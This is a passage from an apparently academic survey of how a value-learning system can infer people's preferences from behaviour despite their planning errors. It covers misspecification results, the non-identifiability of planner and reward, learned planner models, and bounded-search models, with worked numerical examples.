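These tests are encouraging, but each had only one unknown number to infer. In the test with real people, every stage also moved the model straight towards the right answer, whereas progress in psychology is less direct. If a person has two biases that partly cancel out, a model that corrects for only one may do worse than a model that ignores both. The players' errors also had more to do with physics and control than with the branches of a long plan.

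### Which errors the standard models can absorb

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought a guarantee that holds for every reward function. Let f be the learner's model of how the person plans, g the way the person actually chooses, and R* the person's true reward. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R̃ such that f(R̃) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R̃ is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that the learner would recover an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that f can produce any behaviour that g produces.

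Skalse and Abate used two definitions of equivalent rewards. The weaker requires only that the same plans be best under both rewards, while the stronger requires both to rank all plans in the same order. The stronger definition matters for an assistant that can't find the best plan and has to compare imperfect ones.

| Learner's model | Errors that leave the best plans unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
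|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Maximum causal entropy is a relative of Boltzmann rationality in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

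A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred rewards. If the person has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner infers rewards twice as large but ranks plans in the same order. In the last section, β mattered a great deal because the learner had few observations and was also wrong about how far ahead the person looked.

For long plans, the important entry is the middle one in the first column of errors. The Boltzmann model can tolerate a very high rate of mistakes, as long as the person still chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. With two options, picking the better one 51% of the time is enough. The person who can't see R doesn't meet this condition, because they usually take A when B is better. Neither do people who regularly avoid a profitable path because it starts with a large loss.

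### A slightly wrong discount rate or slightly wrong odds

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. A version of Skalse and Abate's three-state example with numbers shows why. A traveller can go straight to a destination, which is worth 1, or make a stop on the way. The table gives three possible reward functions for the detour:

| Reward on reaching the stop | Reward on the next step | Value of the detour if γ = 0.90 | Value of the detour if γ = 0.91 |
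|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −900 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 900 | −1,000 | 0 | −10 |

A traveller with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves identically in all three rows, so a learner has to give the same answer for all of them. But if the learner assumes 0.91, the detour is the best plan in the second row and the direct route is best in the others, so its answer must be wrong for at least one row. With larger rewards, an even smaller difference in the discount factor would have the same effect. This matters in practice because developers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and studies of how people discount the future produce a wide range of estimates.

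Wrong beliefs about the environment cause the same trouble. Suppose a person thinks an action has a 50% chance of success, but it really succeeds 60% of the time. If success is worth 1,000 to them and failure −1,000, they value the action at 0, though at the real odds it is worth 200. Someone who cared about neither outcome would also value it at 0, so a learner that assumes people know the real odds can't tell the two people apart from their behaviour. Errors of this size are realistic, since students in Nilsson and colleagues' study made larger ones when they judged the chance that two events would both happen.

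These results count two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they can't show whether a slightly wrong discount factor might cause only a slight error. Skalse and Abate (2023) name this limitation in a plain-language summary, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), therefore measures the distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if they rank all plans in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. For a wide class of planner models that includes all three standard ones, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, however small the error in the discount factor or the odds.

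The same paper proves that small errors in predicted behaviour can also be serious for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. With β = 1, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses A 49.75% of the time, so they behave almost identically despite their opposite rankings. Confusing these two people would do very little harm, because both value the two options almost equally. But the theorem still holds if the learner considers only rewards of a fixed overall size, because large rewards that cancel out, like those in the table, can hide a small difference.

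Even a correct model of human planning isn't enough if the system later uses the learned reward under different conditions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the three standard models give no guarantee if the discount factor or the odds of each outcome change after learning. The learned reward could then rank plans in exactly the opposite order from the true reward. An assistant that gives more weight to the distant future than the person did faces this risk.

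### Why the two sets of results differ

Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best, which rules out sets of rewards like the three in the table. In their gridworlds, the learner knew the waypoint was worth 1 and had to infer only the goal's value. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and analyze the worst one. They acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which plans are best.

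They also object to Hong and colleagues' measure of reward error, which is based on the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, while switching a tiny reward from positive to negative barely changes them but reverses the ranking. This matters less when the unknown is something like the position of a landing pad, where distance has an obvious meaning.

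### Short planning depth is not steep discounting

Steep discounting and a short planning depth both make people neglect the future, so a learner might try to represent one by the other. But discounting shrinks a reward further with each step of delay, while a short planning depth leaves rewards at full value up to a point and ignores them after that. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of R = 10 on the third step is worth 2.5, which beats an immediate reward of 1. Someone who looks only two steps ahead would take the immediate reward however large R is.

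People with a short planning depth also change their minds when a larger reward comes into view. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 on the second step and another gives 10 on the third. A person who looks two steps ahead prefers the first option now but switches, if they still can, once the 10 is within two steps. Someone with a constant discount factor never switches, because the two rewards keep the same relative weight. Under hyperbolic discounting, where a reward's weight drops quickly over the first few steps and slowly after that, people switch the other way, towards the smaller reward as it gets close. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extended their analysis to hyperbolic discounting because it describes people better than a constant rate does.

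Chan and colleagues tested what happens when a learner confuses a short planning depth with steep discounting. Whichever one the simulated person had, a learner that assumed the other still did better than one that assumed noise. The two-option example suggests that this is because each choice misleads the learner less. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.5, one choice of A moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of R = 0, compared with 5,900 to 1 under the noise model. But seven such choices move the odds further than one choice does under the noise model, so with enough data the learner still becomes certain of the wrong answer.

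A discount factor of 0.1 would keep the odds close to even but would distort what the learner infers about nearer rewards. If the person gives up 1 now for a reward of 3 at the next step, this learner will conclude that the reward is probably worth more than 10. No single discount factor reproduces a sharp limit. The limit also changes with time pressure, as it did for the players in Snider and colleagues' study.

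### Which assumptions fit long plans?

The guarantee from Hong and colleagues is of little use to a learner that treats errors in long plans as noise. If the person in the two-option example takes A 73% of the time and R is 10, D is about 6, so the model's error is not small. The person's choices also don't depend on R, so no single value of R fits them best and their curve is flat, which violates both conditions. The model's curve is nearly flat as well, with c about 0.00012 for β = 1 and values of R between 0 and 10. Even if D were only 0.01, the guarantee would limit the squared error to about 160, but the squared error can't exceed 100 anyway.

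Errors in long plans share the most damaging feature of Hong and colleagues' worst case, even though that case looks contrived. In both, the errors fall on the observations that matter for learning preferences. A learner finds out how much people value late rewards mainly by watching them choose between early and late ones, and short-sighted people get many of those choices wrong.

Skalse and Abate's worst cases, on the other hand, are probably too pessimistic for everyday rewards. A learner helping the baker can safely assume that filling in the council's form doesn't give her a reward of −900, followed by one of 1,000. But such knowledge doesn't correct a wrong assumption about planning depth. In the two-option example, that error misled the learner even though it had only two values of R to consider.

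We can more plausibly hope for a model that captures the kind of error people make and is only slightly wrong about its size. Suppose a learner assumes that people look three steps ahead when they really look two. It will misinterpret choices that depend on the third step, just as the noise model does. But it will draw no conclusions about rewards at the fourth step or later, whereas the noise model will treat people's neglect of those rewards as evidence that they don't want them.

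## Can behaviour alone reveal both what people want and how they err?

A value learner that isn't given the right planner model can't infer both that model and the reward function from behaviour alone, however much behaviour it sees. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The learner also needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions, and later work has tried to find out how weak that assumption can be.

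### Many explanations for the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The person's behaviour is the result:

π = p(R)

They assume the learner already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The learner still has to work out which pair produced π.

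The person in the two-option example takes 1 now (option A) over 10 on the third step (option B). All of these pairs account for that choice:

| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best option within two steps | A is worth 1 and B is worth 10 |
| Takes the best option overall | A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 |
| Takes the worst option within two steps | A is worth −1 and B is worth −10 |
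| Takes A regardless of what they want | Nothing is worth anything |
| Takes whatever is most rewarding at this moment | Taking A is rewarding in itself |

The general proof uses a planner p that produces the observed behaviour π no matter which reward function it receives. Since p(R) = π for every reward function R, every reward function fits the behaviour.

Watching the person in other situations doesn't remove the problem. A learner that sees them choose the 10 from two steps away can reject the second row of the table as it stands. But a perfect planner who values the 10 only when it is at most two steps from the choice would behave the same way. That would be a strange preference, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out. If the learner knew that the person planned perfectly, watching them in enough different environments would reveal their reward function, apart from its scale and zero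 point.

An assistant that knows only π can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Suppose it must choose between two options, each worth somewhere between −1 and 1 to the person. Whichever it picks, the other could be better by 2. If it tosses a coin, it could still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show more generally that, for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible loss.

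### Does it help to prefer the simplest explanation?

Several rows of the table look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this preference doesn't remove the contrived pairs when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

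Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Any program that describes a fitting pair becomes a program for the behaviour once we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. The pair in the fourth row needs the million-bit program, an instruction to ignore the reward function, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The pair in the fifth row needs the same program and an instruction to give a reward of 1 for doing what the program prescribes. Both pairs therefore have descriptions close to the minimum length.

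Reversing a pair also makes its description only slightly longer. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and its description needs only a couple of extra minus signs. The third row of the table is the first row reversed. A learner that settled on the reversed pair would infer that the person wanted the opposite of what they want and was very bad at getting it.

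Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the pair in the fourth row, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the most extreme pairs, but would still allow a contrived reward function with a planner that ignores it in half of all situations and follows it in the rest.

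### How strong is the argument about simplicity?

A pair close to the minimum length may still be much less probable than a slightly shorter one. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If a reasonable account of someone's wants and errors happened to be the shortest program for their behaviour, the contrived pairs would contain that program plus a few instructions, which would make them less probable. The contrived pairs can be more probable only if the reasonable account is longer than they are.

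Armstrong and Mindermann believe the description of a reasonable pair is much longer, but they present this as a conjecture and call their arguments "mostly qualitative". One argument is that the description must include how large a mistake each action is in every situation. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would have to include both effects. Another argument is that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing a case for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive wants from behaviour without finding one.

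These arguments show that a reasonable pair would be complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. A full statement of the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe would be long, but it might still be the shortest description of everything that happens. Similarly, if the brain contains something like wants that feed into a planner, the shortest program for behaviour might have the same two parts. The argument about mistakes is stronger, but it assumes that there is no simple way to work out from behaviour which actions are mistakes, and nobody has shown whether that is true. If it is, a reasonable pair has to contain that information in addition to the behaviour, which makes it longer.

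The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. Its extra minus signs might make it somewhat less likely, but this depends on the programming language. Engineers often describe a problem as minimising a quantity, and the reversed pair could be the shorter one in a language built around minimising. Simplicity therefore gives little protection against the worst error. The claim that the other contrived pairs would beat a reasonable one is plausible but unproven.

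### Asking people, or looking inside

If the person tells the learner, "I'd rather have had the 10," that statement is also behaviour, and a planner that ignores the reward function could produce it too. The learner can use the statement only if it assumes that people usually know what they want and say so truthfully.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help reveal what they want when the decision alone doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, with a full house that loses only if her opponent Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he will. If we could see that her calculation used only the cards, we would favour the first explanation.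 But to see that, we would have to know which part of the calculation represented the cards, and labelling the parts of a brain requires further assumptions.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Some of these could be quite weak. Assuming that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random may be enough to reject the reversed pair. But that wouldn't separate the first two rows of the table, since a person who looks two steps ahead and a person who doesn't value B both do reasonably well by their own standards. To separate those, the learner needs a stronger assumption about how people plan.

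### Training a network to plan like the person

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions. In both cases they also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which lets a learner combine evidence from many tasks. However, people may well use different shortcuts in different kinds of task.

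Their planner model was a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts what the person will do at each place on the map. Its layers carry out ten rounds of an approximate Bellman update, the calculation that backward induction repeats. The network is "differentiable", which means a computer can calculate how a small change in the network's parameters or in the rewards would change its predictions. This let the researchers keep the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until its predictions matched the person's behaviour, or keep the planner fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

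They tried two versions:

- **Some known rewards.** The learner first trained its planner on 7,000 tasks where it knew the rewards. It then kept that planner fixed and inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
- **A near-optimal start.** The learner knew none of the person's rewards. It first trained its planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

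The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with walls, seven squares with rewards, and moves that sometimes went astray. There were six types of simulated people: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and two types of hyperbolic discounter. "Naive" discounters expected to resist later temptations but gave in, while "sophisticated" ones planned around them. Each type also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann formula.

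Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred. The table shows the true reward these plans earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The first four methods used the same kind of network, while the last used an exact calculation that assumed optimal planning.

| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Some known rewards | Near-optimal start | Exact, assume optimal |
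|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Short-sighted, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions, but most of the gain over assuming optimal planning came from the noisy people. For the six people without noise, the version with known rewards averaged 86.6%, the same as the network that assumed optimal planning, and for the short-sighted people among them it did slightly worse. Learning the planner therefore helped mainly because nobody had to specify in advance whether a person was noisy, though with noisy discounters it also seems to have captured the bias.

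Shah and colleagues concluded that the drawbacks of the approximate network outweighed its benefits. For the optimal person, the exact calculation earned 98.1%, about ten points more than either learned planner. It also did better than both for every biased person whose choices had no noise, even though its assumption was wrong. It often failed badly when choices were noisy. Real people's choices are noisy, so the case against learned planners is weaker for them.

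The grids also made it easier to score well, because as long as a person eventually walked to the best square, a learner could find that square without understanding the person's other wants. Short-sighted people may never reach it, which probably explains why the exact calculation did worst with them among the people whose behaviour had no noise. Also, no real person will supply complete behaviour in thousands of tasks with known rewards.

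Another comparison illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it produced a planner and rewards that together fitted behaviour well but contained almost nothing about what the people wanted. When the researchers left out the near-optimal start and trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the possible total. Yet this version predicted behaviour better when the researchers moved the walls. For short-sighted people, it predicted 62.8% of actions correctly, compared with 56.1% for the version with the near-optimal start.

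### Learning from tasks with a known goal

The version with known rewards is an example of a broader strategy, in which researchers model how people err where the goal is clear and then apply the model where it isn't. Chess suits this strategy because both players are presumably trying to win. Maia, a chess program that learned from a large collection of human games, predicts the move that a player of a given strength is likely to make, which is often not the best one. The gap between the predicted move and the best move measures a typical error. Laboratory games are also suitable because the experimenters set the payments.

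In the two-option example, the learner could first watch the person in games where one outcome is known to be worth 10. If they take the 10 when it is two steps away but miss it when it is three steps away, the learner can infer that they look two steps ahead. When they later pass up an outcome of unknown value three steps away, the learner will draw no conclusion about its value.

This works only if people plan the same way in both settings. If someone looks three steps ahead in the game but only two when planning their career, the learner will make the original mistake about the third step. In the reverse case, the learner will miss real evidence about the third step. It may also conclude that someone dislikes a job when they gave it up for a benefit the learner thinks they can't foresee. Players in Snider and colleagues' disc game looked less far ahead when the discs moved faster, so a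 change of pace alone could cause such a mismatch.

Even when a person's goal seems known, they may also have other goals. Participants in an experiment want to earn money, but they may also want to finish quickly, and a chess player may choose a risky attack because it is fun. If the learner ignores these wants, it will mistake their effects for planning errors and then wrongly correct for those errors when it infers preferences in other settings.

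### Models trained on human choices

Laboratory data on human choices now cover far more than chess and planning games. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The experiments include risk-taking, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The critical commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

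In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a model that predicts choices supplies the policy, π. Even a perfect model would not determine which pair of planner and reward function produced the choices. But a value learner could use such a model as its planner, by giving it a description of a person with a particular goal and having it predict what that person would do. The learner would repeat this for each candidate goal and favour the goals that made the real person's behaviour most likely.

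For this to work, the predictions must change in the right way when the stated goal changes. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) argue that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. If it relies on patterns in the training experiments and makes little use of the instructions, it could score well on those experiments and still be useless for comparing goals. Other critics have tested it outside the range of human ability. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) describes complaints that it could recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. A model without human memory limits is unlikely to be reliable for studying how people judge long plans, where many errors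 seem to come from those limits.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose language models and found that they greatly overestimated human rationality. The researchers took 9,831 choices between gambles for which they had real human answers, and compared both the human choices and the models' predictions with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with the real choices. More capable models generally predicted choices closer to the rule. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what humans had done.

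The same study also tested the reverse inference. In 47 cases, people and models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and judged what that person preferred. GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. So if developers check a model's inferences by asking human judges whether they look sensible, the judges may approve the error the developers are trying to catch.

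Later studies are mixed on whether language models err as people do. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that language models simulating participants in business experiments reproduced the direction of human biases, but on average made decisions closer to the best ones than people did. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models generally followed expected utility. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Judging the probabilities in a long plan is a belief task, so a value learner built on such a model might miss many of the errors people make in it.

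A model can also match human choices for the wrong reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked twelve models to choose between a cheaper and a better product. Like people, all of them picked the better one more often when the purchase was described as a treat than when it was described as a routine replacement. According to a leading theory of human choice, people do this because thinking of a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. The researchers could measure sensitivity to price and quality in ten of the models, and only 26% of the combinations of these models and descriptions showed both changes. A learner that relied on such a model could misjudge what a person would do at a different price.

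These later studies examined how models choose, either for themselves or when playing a participant. They didn't ask models to predict a particular person's choices, so they don't show whether the newest models still make the error that Liu and colleagues found.

### People who are still learning

The methods so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. But someone who has just moved to a new city may try several restaurants before finding one they like, and their early choices are a poor guide to their taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer in such cases, when the observer sees only the person's choices and not the rewards the person learns from.

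The paper first considers a "no-regret" learner, someone whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. Suppose each choice can lose at most 1, and the person loses no more than 100 in total over 10,000 choices. An observer who always guesses that the person's previous choice was the best one loses at most 101, because these guesses repeat the person's choices one step late.

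But the observer can't always learn how much the person values the other options. Someone who eats at the same restaurant every day might think it is the only good one, or might like every restaurant equally. Either way they have no regret, and the observer can't learn which is true by watching longer. This matters when that restaurant closes and an assistant has to suggest another.

The second kind of person chooses by the Boltzmann formula and gradually learns the true values. Here the observer can recover the values of all the options from how often the person chooses each, provided that it knows β. For two options,

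difference in value = (1/β) · ln(share of choices for A / share of choices for B)

Suppose A is worth 1 more than B and β is 1. For the first 100 choices, the person doesn't know this and picks each option half the time. After that, they choose A 73% of the time. The formula gives a difference of about 0.89 after 1,000 choices and 0.99 after 10,000, because the first 100 choices make up a shrinking share of the record. Good guarantees on some other measures of error, such as whether the observer can reliably identify the best action, are still conjectures.

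Long plans fit neither case well. The person in the two-option example loses 9 every time they take A, and they never learn what B is worth because they never take it. Their regret keeps growing, and an observer who copies them repeats the loss. For tasks with several situations, the limit on the observer's loss rises by 1 for each situation, and a long conditional plan contains an enormous number of them. Most people write a thesis or choose a first career only once, so they have little chance to learn from repetition.

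### Limiting how bad the mistakes can be

A learner can also assume only a limit on how much reward people lose through their errors, without describing how they err. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with a number ε for each person, the most that person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. Their method then keeps every reward function under which the person's shortfall is at most ε. When several people share a goal, the method keeps only the reward functions that pass this test for all of them.

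In the two-option example, a person who takes A gives up R − 1 if R is greater than 1. A learner that allows for losses of up to ε therefore keeps every value of R up to 1 + ε. With ε = 0, it concludes that R is at most 1, as it would for a perfect planner. With ε = 2, it keeps values up to 3, which still excludes the true value of 10. The true value remains possible only if ε is at least 9, and then the choice reveals very little. But if a second person looks three steps ahead, never errs and chooses B, the learner can also infer that R is at least 1.

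Kim and colleagues proved that a group of people can reveal which behaviour is best even if none of them behaves that way. The proof requires correct limits and people whose behaviour covers enough of the task to rule out the wrong reward functions. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each simulated person knew about only one portal. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the best route's shortfall under the inferred rewards fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, which assumes noisy choice and fits one reward function to everyone's behaviour, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

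They also trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that called for five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made mistakes with the others. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred the fully correct solution to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Across all group sizes, the maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

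The method still needs assumptions. A reward function that values everything equally passes every test, because every choice is equally good under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the reward functions that pass, one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from some behaviour known to be worse. They acknowledge that the limits on people's errors may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up.

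The simulated people made up for each other's gaps because each knew a different shortcut. Real people can do the same when they know different things, as doctors and patients often do. But adding people doesn't help with errors that most of them share, such as pruning. If everyone stops at the second step of a plan, the learner needs another way to find out what they think of the third.

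## How can a learner model someone who plans only a few steps ahead?

A learner that doesn't know how far ahead a person looks can treat planning depth as a second unknown and infer it together with the reward. In the two-option example, the person chooses between 1 now (option A) and R on the third step (option B). Suppose the learner thinks R is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the person is equally likely to look two steps ahead or all the way to the end. That makes four possible people, each with a prior probability of 0.25. If the person chooses A once, and β is 1 as before, the probabilities become:

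| Planning depth | R | Probability of choosing A | Probability after one choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 0 | 0.731 | 0.333 |
| Two steps | 10 | 0.731 | 0.333 |
| All steps | 0 | 0.731 | 0.333 |
| All steps | 10 | 0.000123 | 0.00006 |

The choice practically rules out the far-sighted person who wants R. The other three people were equally likely to choose A, and two of them don't value R. The odds that R is 0 are therefore 2 to 1, compared with 5,900 to 1 for a learner that takes a full horizon for granted. Averaging over the two depths gives the same result:

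P(A | R = 0) = 0.731

P(A | R = 10) = 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.000123 = 0.366

More choices of A leave the odds at 2 to 1, because the three remaining people predict them equally well.

To learn more, the learner needs data from a choice in which R arrives on the second step, early enough for both kinds of planner to take it into account. Someone who values R at 10 will almost certainly wait for it, while someone who values it at 0 will wait only 27% of the time. If the person waits once, the probability that R is 10 rises from 0.33 to 0.65, and if they wait three times it reaches 0.96. After three waits, the probability that they look only two steps ahead also rises, from 0.67 to 0.98. Both kinds of planner would have waited, but if the person wants R, only a short planning depth can explain their earlier choice of A.

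If the person also takes the 1 in the near choice, the odds that R is 0 rise to about 12,000 to 1. The probability of a short planning depth then returns to 0.5, because someone who doesn't want R behaves the same way at any depth. So a learner can find out how far ahead people look only from choices about things they want.

The exact prior on depth matters fairly little, as long as it isn't zero. If the learner starts with a probability w that the person looks only two steps ahead, the odds for R = 0 can't rise above 1/w. With w = 0.01, the odds stop at 100 to 1, and four near choices reverse them. A learner that has ruled out short-sightedness and seen 20 choices of A would need about 130 near choices to reverse its odds.

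The learner must also include the right explanation among those it considers. A person who looks all the way ahead but has a discount factor of 0.3 values the 10 at 3 on the second step and at 0.9 on the third. They would usually wait in the near choice and slightly prefer the 1 in the far one, much like the short-sighted person. A much larger R would distinguish this person from the short-sighted one.

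### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues used joint inference of this kind for people who give in to temptation or have false beliefs. They described a person by a set θ of unknowns, consisting of the person's utilities, beliefs about the world, discount rate k, reliability and type. The learner updates on all of them at once:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

The simulated people discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the same person would rather wait when both are far off. The expected utility of an action is

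EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The average is over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the person expects to take there. A naive person expects to weigh rewards later as they do now, while a sophisticated person correctly expects to reweigh them at each step with d reset to 0.

In the paper's main example, someone walks through a small town looking for lunch. Suppose they value a donut at 6 and a meal at the vegetarian café at 12, and that k = 1. The donut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it.

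| Where the person stands | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 12 / 6 = 2 |
| At the donut shop | 6 / 1 = 6 | 12 / 3 = 4 |

A naive person sets out for the café and ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated person foresees this, so they value the direct route at 1.5. If a six-step detour avoids the donut shop, they value it at 12/7, or about 1.7, and take it.

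A learner that expects only random noise can't easily explain the naive person's walk, because it is a poor way to reach either place. A learner that allows for temptation can infer that the café is worth between 9 and 18, because the person wouldn't have headed for a café worth less than 9 and would have walked past the donuts for one worth more than 18. Evans and colleagues' model similarly inferred that the café was worth more than the donuts, but not too much more. The only other explanation it found was a very high level of noise.

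The detour has another possible explanation. It also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. Perhaps the person wanted noodles, didn't know the shop was closed, and settled for the café. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. The 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed and had chosen the café before rated explanations involving temptation highest. Another 71 people, who wrote their own explanations without this background, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation. Temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, like the one from 9 to 18 above, so it is less probable when nothing else is known.

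In the earlier example with three trips, the model's probability of 0.59 was close to the human judges' answers. That probability depends on the prior and rises if the learner thinks very noisy choices are less likely. Agreement with human judges is also weak evidence of accuracy, given what Liu and colleagues found. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted future work to find a better standard.

The learner could do exact calculations only because the example was small. It let each unknown take a limited number of values and checked every combination. With ten values for each of six unknowns, it would have to work out the plans of a million possible people.

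### A search that stops and starts again

Hyperbolic discounters still consider every step. Evans and Goodman wrote a workshop paper on "bounded agents", which model people who don't. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes such models as giving zero reward to everything beyond a time horizon. The short-sighted person in the two-option example plans this way.

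A model that gives no value to anything after the last step a person plans works badly when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose someone is trying to reach a gem that is 20 moves away in a maze. If the model assumes they look only five moves ahead, every move has the same value, so it predicts that they will wander at random. Real people head roughly towards the gem and work out the details as they go.

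Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model a person who searches for a while, follows the most promising partial plan, and then searches again. The search explores places in the maze one at a time, and each place has an estimated total cost:

f = cost of getting there + rough guess of the distance still to go

The person explores places in a partly random order that favors those with the lowest f. The number of places they explore before acting, their search budget, is also random, and the main settings imply an average of about 38. They then carry out the partial plan without further thought until it ends or something unexpected happens.

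In this model, the person carries out plans correctly but makes mistakes by thinking too little. In one of the paper's examples, the person wants a blue gem behind several locked doors, and each key opens only one door. They use their only key on the nearest door because it brings them closer to the gem. They should have collected two more keys first, and now they can't reach the gem. A learner that considers only successful plans would have trouble explaining this choice. A learner that uses the search-budget model can explain it as the start of a plan to get the blue gem, made by someone who stopped searching too early.

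To infer the goal, the learner keeps a set of hypotheses, usually ten for each possible goal. Each hypothesis pairs a goal with a partial plan. When the person moves, the learner raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the move and lowers the weight of the others. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the person reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

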